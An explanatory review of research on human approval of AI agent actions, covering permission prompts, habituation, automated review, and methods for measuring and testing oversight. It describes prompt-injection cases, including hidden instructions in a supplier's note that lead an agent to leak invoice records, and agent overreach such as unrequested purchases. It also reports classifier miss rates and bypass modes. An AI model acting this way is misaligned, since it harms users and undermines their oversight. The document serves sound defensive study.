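Testers blocked only 5% of the commands that automated review missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so the two tended to miss the same commands. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, or 0.6 percentage points more than automated review alone. Users might read prompts more carefully if they saw only the few that automated review couldn't settle, but Anthropic didn't test this.

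### From 17% to 5%

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automated review did equally well throughout, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise.

It's unclear whether repetition caused the fall, because Anthropic doesn't say that the vendor randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If the vendor always showed it after 20 minutes, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, who may have read less from the start. Their detection rate could then be lower even if nobody's attention had changed. Randomly assigning each tester to see the command as, say, the 5th or the 55th prompt would solve this problem, if few people quit before reaching it.

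Even if the fall in detection is real, it explains only a small part of the testers' poor performance. They approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so if they had stayed at that level, the overall detection rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. Habituation could explain more of the poor performance if "early" includes people who had already answered several prompts, because attention often drops most over the first few. Testers may also have already been in the habit of clicking through dialogs before the test.

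A real fall could also come from tiredness or growing trust in the agent. Anthropic reports no test of breaks or redesigned prompts, which would help separate these causes from habituation.

### Low stakes and a missing false-alarm rate

The testers were paid to complete a study on somebody else's system, so they had little reason to stop work over a suspicious command. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. Developers would probably refuse more often if a command could erase their own laptops. It's also unclear how much the testers resembled developers, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article and "paid developers" in a chart caption.

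A more basic gap is that Anthropic gives no rate at which either the testers or automated review blocked harmless commands in the experiment. A reviewer who blocks everything catches every dangerous command, so a detection rate means little by itself. The missing rate also affects how we should read the fall over a session. Suppose that testers refused 3% of harmless prompts at the start, about as often as Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general. With a detection rate of 17%, their sensitivity (d′) would be 0.93. The fall to 5% could then mean either of two things:

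- If they still refused 3% of harmless prompts, their sensitivity had dropped to 0.24, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones.
- If they now refused only 0.5%, their sensitivity was still 0.93. They could tell the commands apart as well as before but had become more reluctant to refuse anything.

A clearer prompt might help in the first case. In the second, testers would need a reason to believe that refusing is sometimes right.

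Anthropic was also assessing its own product and used the result to justify making it the default. The company published totals but not the commands, so outsiders can't check whether the commands were unusually easy for automated review to judge. It also reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May had included at least one block, but this figure doesn't show how often the blocks were justified.

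Independent researchers got much worse results with harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 requests that left the scope or risk of the work unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allowed without consulting its classifier. Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues quote Anthropic's own figures for real use at that time, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate.

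Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Auto mode's miss rate therefore depends heavily on which cases researchers choose. The 89% detection rate applies to clearly dangerous commands, and nobody has reported how well people would do on the ambiguous requests that auto mode handled badly.

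### When people expect danger

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports the results of 409,000 decisions in an online game by the software developer Alex Wauters. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the players had particular reason to expect dangerous commands.

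The average player caught 66% of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. By comparison, Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. This suggests many people can recognise such a command when they are looking for one.

However, players also blocked many safe commands. They refused `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Blocking a fifth would still be too many in real work. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user with that rate would stop the agent needlessly about 200 times for each dangerous command they caught.

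This fits the research on rare targets, but the game and Anthropic's study also differed in their people, commands and incentives, since the game awarded points for catching threats. Wauters could isolate the effect of expecting danger by randomly assigning players to versions with different shares of dangerous commands.

Expecting danger also didn't make players read everything on the screen. The command they missed most was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It looks as routine as `npm test`, but it runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The history just above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside server. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

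Players' accuracy improved over the first few commands and worsened towards the end. Wauters sees signs of fatigue in the decline, but acknowledges that players may have rushed as the clock ran out. A short game with a countdown can't show how a developer's attention changes over a working day.

### Fewer prompts but more approvals

If repeated prompts wear people out, letting users settle some decisions in advance should help. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, errands and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions the user hadn't asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

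Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

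| Design | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that were overreach | Overreach prompts approved | All overreach blocked |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Approval of every action | 18.0 | 39% | 40.3% | 60% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 70% | 46.1% | 54% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 52% | 66.8% | 40% |

People who set standing rules saw far fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked less than people with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

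Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%), which left the decision until the assistant asked. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under standing rules, 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

These approvals are hard to explain by fatigue alone. If more prompts make people less careful, participants who saw 11 prompts should have approved less overreach than those who saw 18, but they approved more of it for each of the seven actions. The rarity of overreach doesn't explain the result either, because overreach made up a larger share of the prompts under standing rules than when participants approved every action.

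The two approval rates aren't directly comparable, because people with standing rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for that category. The 66.8% excludes those who chose "never", who might have refused. But this explains only a small part of the difference. If we include everything the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of all overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when participants had to approve each action.

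Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, or made later prompts seem like a formality, but the study can't show whether either explanation is right. Before the task, Yan also asked participants how an assistant should handle similar actions. In 56 cases, participants who had answered "never" later got a prompt about the matching action, and in 24 of those cases they changed their minds and approved it. People reported feeling in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection they had.

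The results don't rule out fatigue over longer periods, because the whole session took about 11 minutes and nobody saw more than 18 prompts. Overreach also isn't necessarily dangerous. Under every design, at least 84% of participants who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, and many of them may have been glad of the help.

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules design because that group was smaller, so recruitment was not fully random. In the original random sample of 94 people, those with standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). The difference therefore didn't come from the later recruits, although only 16 of the 94 had standing rules.

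The automated review in this study would have protected users better if it had blocked actions instead of asking about them. It referred all seven cases of overreach to participants, who then approved nearly half. Blocking everything it referred would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including a taxi to the airport.

### Showing the reviewer what an action would do

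Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. Suppose a user tells her agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, and the prompt doesn't show the file's contents.

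Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens on cases like this one and on simpler violations. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
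| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen stated that the attachment contained raw invoice records and that sending it would give them to the auditor. The volunteer had to decide whether sending it would break the user's instructions.

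Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence for that is weak. After adjustment, volunteers who saw the consequence approved unsafe requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower than those who had to work it out from the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. They also decided about five seconds faster.

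Volunteers with the fuller screens also refused more legitimate requests, so part of the gain came from greater willingness to refuse. But they were also better at telling legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. In the pooled data, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the simplest screen to about 1.8 with the last one, while the criterion, which is lower when people refuse more readily, fell from 0.75 to 0.19.

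Volunteers took about 17 seconds longer per request with the last screen than with the simplest one, and they caught 31 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, the extra time is worthwhile only if an unsafe action causes more than about 15 hours of lost work on average. If 1 in 50 is unsafe, the threshold is about 46 minutes. An agent's maker could therefore use the last screen for actions such as deleting old files or sending data to other people, but not for test runs. Volunteers expected many unsafe requests in this study, so people who rarely see one may benefit less from the screen.

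When a violation depended on several linked steps, showing volunteers the consequence did not reduce unsafe approvals. They approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the consequence or only the log. A screen also can't show a consequence until someone has worked it out. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations. If the software misses a violation, the user may see a reassuring summary of a harmful action.

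Simply telling people that something may be wrong has less effect. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email with agents that attackers had compromised. Afterwards, they asked the participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

Only 8.6% of participants who saw a general notice at the start reported noticing a possible problem. The share was 20% among those who saw a reminder beside every answer, and still only 25% among those interrupted by a risk warning when the agent's output was suspicious. These figures are approximate because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes.

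The alert helped most when people could easily check the output. It raised the share who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and make the risk easy to verify. Some participants who missed the problem said the alerts had made them trust the system more.

People can also put effort into checking the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They felt about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. A maker that measured only review time would have counted much of this work as good oversight.

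### When to ask during a task

An agent also has to choose when to interrupt the user. If it asks after every step, delegating the work saves the user little or no effort. If it asks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for finding the schedule of checks that takes the least time.

They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. People usually confirmed whether the result was right, looked back through the steps for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there. The model adds up the expected time for all of this. If the user last checked the work after step i, the expected remaining time with the next check after step j is

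T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Qₘ × [Dₘ + Kₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm the result at step j, and P is the chance that every step since the last check was right. Qₘ is the chance that the first error happened at step m, and the sum covers every step from i + 1 to j. Dₘ, Kₘ and Rₘ are the times to find that error, correct it and redo the affected steps. V is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from each point.

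A shopping task from the study shows why early checks can help. It had eight steps of about 20 seconds each, and the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so the chance of an error in the first four steps was 41%. A check after step four would catch that error before the agent wasted 80 seconds on the other four steps. This would save 33 seconds on average, not counting the time the check takes. If the agent got 99% of its steps right, the average saving would be only about 3 seconds, and the check probably wouldn't be worth it.

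Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Participants took 229 seconds on average with the model's schedule and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The model's schedule cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when it made it in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the model's schedule, and most said the extra checks didn't disrupt their work.

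So more checks don't always annoy people. These participants had good reason to welcome them, since the agent made a mistake in six of their seven trials. A developer whose agent has run the tests correctly forty times benefits much less from another check. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as shopping, even though the agent often failed at them.

In the model, a user who checks the work always notices an error, but the results from Anthropic's testers show that this can be far from true. If shoppers noticed only 13.6% of errors, the check after step four would save 4.5 seconds on average instead of 33. People may well be better at spotting a wrong item in a shopping basket than a dangerous command, but a schedule of checks for a real agent would need to account for the chance that they miss the problem.

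The model also minimises time rather than harm. It assumes the agent can redo anything it gets wrong, so it could place the next check after the agent has deleted `old-build`, when the developer can no longer get the folder back. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears to be. If the action is irreversible, the check has to come before it.

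## How to measure override habituation in an AI agent

An agent's maker has a log of every answer users give to permission prompts, but can't tell from the log alone whether users have stopped reading them. Dangerous prompts are so rare that catching or missing them barely changes the totals. A better method is to show users test prompts for dangerous actions at random times, record how many they reject, and keep users who turn the prompts off in the count.

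### Why the approval rate is not enough

Let q be the base rate, h the detection rate and f the share of safe actions that users block. The rejection rate r, the share of all prompts that users refuse, is then

r = qh + (1 − q)f

Claude Code's users reject 3% of prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, then f, the share of safe prompts that users reject, is 2.90% if they catch every dangerous prompt and 3.00% if they catch none. A week of unfamiliar work could easily change f by more than that difference, so it is hard to tell from the overall rejection rate whether users are paying attention.

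More data would hardly help. If detection fell from 17% to 5%, as it did among Anthropic's testers, and f stayed the same, the rejection rate would fall by 0.012 percentage points. A maker would need about 32 million prompts from before the fall and another 32 million from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, and f would have to stay almost perfectly constant throughout.

The same arithmetic applies to the rise in Claude Code's approval rate from 93% to 97%. If 0.1% of actions are dangerous, approving more of them could account for at most 0.1 percentage points of that 4-point rise. The rest must come from users approving more harmless actions.

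### What to measure instead

Because real dangers are rare, the software can test the user with a seeded prompt. It shows her a command that looks dangerous, but nothing harmful runs whatever she answers. The software's maker knows the right answer, so every test produces a usable result. Other measures help explain that result.

| Measure | What it can show | What can mislead |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
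| Detection rate on seeded test prompts | Whether users stop a danger they ought to recognise | Tests that look fake or are easier than real dangers |
| Share of safe actions blocked | Whether users catch dangers only by refusing more of everything | Users also refuse safe actions that are unhelpful |
| Decision time | Whether users had time to read | Experts read fast, and a slow answer may come from someone who was away |
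| Opening of details | Whether users look for more information when the stakes rise | A clear prompt leaves little to look up |
| Change with the number of earlier prompts | Whether attention declines with repetition | Tiredness and trust also grow during a session |
| Recovery after a break | Whether the decline is temporary | Both habituation and tiredness should partly recover |
| Spread to new kinds of prompt | Whether routine prompts dull attention to unfamiliar ones | The new kind may be harder to judge |
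| Time to first session bypass | How long people put up with prompts | Some people have good reasons to use bypass from the start |
| Later regret or reversal | Whether users still want the override on reflection | Users never notice some of the harm |

Test prompts need commands that people agree are dangerous, because a user who approves a command that experts disagree about hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A maker could use only commands that nearly all independent experts would block, but the results would then apply only to clear dangers.

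Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they dealt with the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Pauses in typing would therefore have been a misleading sign of inattention. The rate of keystrokes did not distinguish between the two outcomes.

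Asking people how well they did is only slightly better. In the same study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful for comparing the same person's performance across tasks. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed another, and they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the defect.

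Eye tracking has a similar limit. Vance and colleagues concluded from their five-day experiment that eye tracking is a valid measure of habituation to warnings. But in *Looks Fine to Me*, gaze did not reliably distinguish tasks where a person caught a defect from tasks where she missed it. Eye tracking may be good enough to show that a group's attention is declining, but not to judge one developer's approval.

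Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for warning signs in these measures, such as people reviewing faster while approving just as often, or spending no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. The first sign could also come from an expert who recognises commands quickly, so a maker should check it against seeded tests before concluding that people have stopped reading.

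### Sensitivity and response bias

The detection rate and the share of safe actions blocked together give the two signal detection measures, sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c). Yan's participants who approved every action by hand blocked 59.6% of overreach and let 94.1% of the necessary actions go ahead, so they blocked 5.9% of those. Treating overreach as the danger gives

d′ = z(0.596) − z(0.059) = 0.243 + 1.563 = 1.81

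c = −½ (0.243 − 1.563) = 0.66

The positive criterion means that users leaned towards approval. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have blocked 82% of overreach, but also 18% of the actions they needed. A maker could therefore raise the detection rate considerably by making users more suspicious, without making them better at telling overreach from needed actions.

These formulas assume that dangerous actions vary in how alarming they look about as much as safe ones do. That fails in baggage screening, where some weapons are obvious and others are well hidden. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told 31 professional screeners to be more willing to report a threat. Their d′ fell, although the instruction shouldn't have changed their ability to recognise threats. An alternative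 measure stayed constant:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here H is the detection rate, F is the share of safe items that people flag, and s is the spread of the safe items divided by that of the dangerous ones. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting dₐ with s = 0.5 alongside d′ when nobody has measured s.

The choice between d′ and dₐ can reverse a conclusion about habituation. Suppose users block 80% of test dangers and 10% of safe actions early in a session, but 60% and 2% later. Their sensitivity rises from 2.12 to 2.31 when measured by d′, but falls from 1.88 to 1.62 when measured by dₐ with s = 0.5. Dangerous commands probably vary a lot too, since `rm -rf` on a home folder is much easier to recognise than an innocent-looking script that leaks data. A maker should therefore report both measures, along with the two rates behind them.

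Calculating sensitivity for each person takes many prompts. If someone blocks every danger, their rate is 1, and z(1) is infinite. Caruso and colleagues use a standard correction that replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. Yan's study had seven cases of overreach and eleven necessary actions, so a perfect performance would score only 3.16 with this correction. With one test prompt per person, a maker can estimate sensitivity only for the group.

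### Separating habituation from its rivals

Users could also miss more dangers because they are tired, have come to trust the agent or have learned that dangers are rare. To tell these causes apart, the maker has to change one condition at a time and randomly choose which users get the change.

The maker should first randomise when the test prompt appears, for example as the 5th or the 55th prompt of the day. It should compare only people who reach 55 prompts, because otherwise the late group would contain only heavy users. It should also rotate the dangerous commands between the early and late positions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so harder tests at the end of a session could easily look like habituation.

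Varying the frequency of prompts helps to distinguish habituation from a reasonable response to false alarms. One group could see 1 test among 50 prompts, a second 1 among 100 and a third 2 among 100. Tests make up the same share of prompts in the first and third groups, so lower detection in the third would suggest that repetition is the cause. The second and third groups see the same number of prompts, so lower detection in the second would suggest that the rarity of danger is the cause. Both comparisons should use tests at the same position in the session.

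Changing the prompt's design late in the session separates habituation from tiredness better than a break does, since a break should relieve both. Half of the users should start with design A and switch to B, and the other half should do the reverse, so that the effect of the change isn't confused with the effect of a more striking design. Kirwan and colleagues checked for tiredness in another way, by mixing 20 images that appeared only once among images that appeared six times. General tiredness would have weakened the response to both kinds of image, but in nearly every brain region they analysed, the response to the new images stayed stronger than the response to the last showing of the repeated ones.

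Following the same users for weeks shows whether their attention recovers overnight and declines faster each day, but repeated testing can change how they respond. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. To avoid mistaking the effects of practice for a change in attention, an agent's maker could leave some users untested until week four, then compare their first test with the first test other users took in week one.

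### When the most fatigued users switch to bypass

When users bypass prompts for a whole session, the agent's maker can no longer measure how they respond to them. Zhong and colleagues describe users who turn on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. If the users most tired of prompts do this first, those still receiving prompts can look more attentive as a group even though everyone's attention has declined.

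Suppose 1,000 users begin in Manual mode. The careful half stop 30% of test dangers, and the hurried half stop 10%. Over eight weeks, everyone's detection rate falls by a fifth, and 400 of the hurried users switch to bypass.

| | Careful users | Hurried users | Detection among those who still see prompts | Dangers stopped among all 1,000 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Week 1 | 500 at 30% | 500 at 10% | 20% | 20% |
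| Week 8 | 500 at 24% | 100 at 8%, 400 in bypass | 21% | 13% |

The usual measure, detection among users who see prompts, rises slightly while protection falls by more than a third. It can also make a helpful change look harmful. If an extra step had kept all 400 people from switching to bypass, this measure would be 16% instead of 21%, even though detection among all 1,000 users would be 16% instead of 13%.

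A trial should therefore keep everyone in their originally assigned group, and count a scheduled test as missed if the user is in bypass and no other check would have stopped the action. This measures whether users were protected, not whether they were paying attention. Nobody knows how many of the 400 would have stopped the danger if they had seen it. The detection rate in week 8 would be 13% if none of them would have, and 53% if all of them would have. Reporting that range is more honest than assuming that the people who left resemble those who stayed.

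Allow rules remove prompts more gradually. Once the developer has saved a rule for `npm test`, the prompts she still sees are riskier on average, so her approval rate may fall even if she reads them no more carefully than before. The same problem affected Yan's comparison of approval rates under standing rules. Researchers can keep the basis for comparison constant by logging every action that would have triggered a prompt without the rule.

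### A trial of friction, duration and wording

A maker that wants to redesign its overrides could test three changes at once.

| Factor | First version | Second version |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Friction | One keypress turns on bypass | The user first types a short reason |
| Duration | Bypass ends with the session | Bypass lasts for a week |
| Wording | The prompt shows the command | The prompt also states the effect, such as "Deletes 214 files that existed before this session" |

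Every combination of the three gives eight groups. The maker should assign each person, rather than each prompt or session, to a group, because what a user learns from one prompt affects how she responds to the next. If colleagues share settings, the maker should assign whole teams. Teammates tend to behave alike, so assigning by team multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 20% more people.

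Each user would get one test on a random day in the fourth week. For half of each group the test would replace the 5th action that would normally trigger a prompt, and for the other half the 55th. The main outcome is whether anything stops the dangerous action, including for people in bypass. The maker would also record:

- how often users block safe actions, including ones that merely look dangerous
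- decision time and the opening of details
- time to first bypass, and hours spent in it
- how many users reverse an approval, delete a rule or leave bypass early
- how long users take to finish their work.

Researchers should choose the main outcome and the method of analysis before collecting any data, as Yan did. Otherwise, with this many measures, one will probably improve by chance.

To compare two groups with detection rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of people needed in each is

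n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a fall from 17% to 5% takes about 103 people per group, but most questions a maker cares about require many more.

| Question | People per group | Total |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
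| Does detection fall from 17% early to 5% late? | 103 | 206 |
| Does the new wording raise detection from 10% to 15%? | 683 | 1,366 |
| Does the new wording halve the fall, so that detection ends at 11% instead of 5%? | 933 in each of four groups | 3,732 |
| Does a design cut the share of users who have a real accident from 1% to 0.5%? | About 4,670 | About 9,340 |

The third question, whether a design slows the decline, is the one about habituation. Answering it takes 18 times as many people as answering the first because it means comparing two uncertain declines that differ only slightly. Studying real accidents takes even larger samples because most people never have one and so contribute little information.

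The crossed design needs fewer people because each person counts towards all three comparisons. A sample of 1,366 people, which is enough to test the effect of wording, is also enough to detect an effect of the same size from friction or duration, as long as the changes don't strongly affect one another. Comparing each of the eight groups with every other would take 28 tests, and a strict correction for that many would double the number of people needed per group from 103 to about 206.

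Small trials can easily leave such questions open, as Hossain and colleagues found when they tested each of their approval screens on 20 volunteers.

### Projected threats in airport screening

Airports have run seeded tests on working baggage screeners for years. Threat image projection inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get feedback on their answers, and the airport records their detection rates. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that EU rules at many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

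Screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats inside bags and 65% for threats among loose items in a tray. Screeners who learn to spot fakes can score well without being any better at finding weapons.

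Tests of coding agents would have the same difficulty. If a developer is working on a web shop and the agent asks to delete a database she has never had, she may refuse because the request makes no sense. A realistic test has to use her own folders, tools and current task. Before relying on the results, the maker could check whether a separate group of developers can tell the test prompts from real ones.

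Projected threats are also meant to keep screeners alert by making targets more common. This helps security but complicates measurement, because people who see more threats are more willing to report them. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the agent's maker adds one test per 100 prompts, users see dangerous-looking prompts 11 times as often as they otherwise would, and their detection rate no longer applies to people who see only real prompts. One test per 1,000 prompts only doubles the rate, but a developer with 50 prompts a day would see just one test a month. The maker therefore learns more by spreading infrequent tests across many users than by testing a few users often.

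Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested this idea in a laboratory imitation of breast screening. In one arrangement, pairs of observers searched for targets that appeared in 4% of images. In the other, each observer worked alone on half as many images and was given extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share with targets to 44%. Observers working alone found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. They took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds in the paired arrangement. Because the number of observers also changed, the extra images may not account for the whole difference.

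A test can affect users' behavior after it ends. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of decisions about skin lesions, found that the effects of both prevalence and feedback persisted. A trial that tests each user several times therefore needs long gaps between tests and a group with no earlier tests.

### Feedback, phishing tests and consent

Companies run similar tests by sending employees fake phishing emails, often followed by a lesson for anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of ten such campaigns over eight months, with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. It concludes that the training offered limited value. heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent* reports that interactive lessons tailored to the email cut the risk of falling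 for phishing by about 19%, but few people completed them.

A pop-up lesson after a missed test may help briefly, but it probably won't cure habituation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between, a figure that comes from just six people. This is a reason to withhold feedback until the user has finished her part in the trial when measuring habituation, but to give it immediately when training users, and to expect the effect to fade.

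It's also uncertain whether people who fail tests are at greater risk in real life. In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues examined this for phishing by comparing scores on a detection task with data from a long-running field study of people's computer security habits. An agent's maker could similarly check whether users who miss tests later restore more deleted files or withdraw more permissions.

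Keeping the tests secret makes them more realistic but conflicts with consent. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra images because they could not have deceived professional radiologists in a clinic. A maker could ask users to agree to occasional tests over three months without saying when the tests will come or what they will look like. People who agree may be more careful than average, but randomly assigning them to groups would still allow a fair comparison. They should be able to withdraw at any time. The maker should run no tests while someone is repairing a live system, because a false alarm could delay urgent work.

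Employers may be tempted to use the results to rank staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and subject to Goodhart's law: a measure stops working well once people are rewarded for meeting it. Developers might learn to recognise tests or refuse anything unusual. A few tests are also weak evidence about one person, since someone who stops half of all dangers would miss four tests in a row about 6% of the time. The employer needs only group results to measure habituation.

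The most serious risk of testing users with fake prompts is that they stop believing the real ones. A developer who knows that some alarming prompts are fake might approve a real deletion because she assumes nothing will happen. Tests usually give her good reason to assume this, because they display one command and run another or none at all. A safer method is to have the agent create a decoy folder with a realistic name and then ask to delete it. Approving the prompt would delete the folder, as described, but she would lose nothing she needed.
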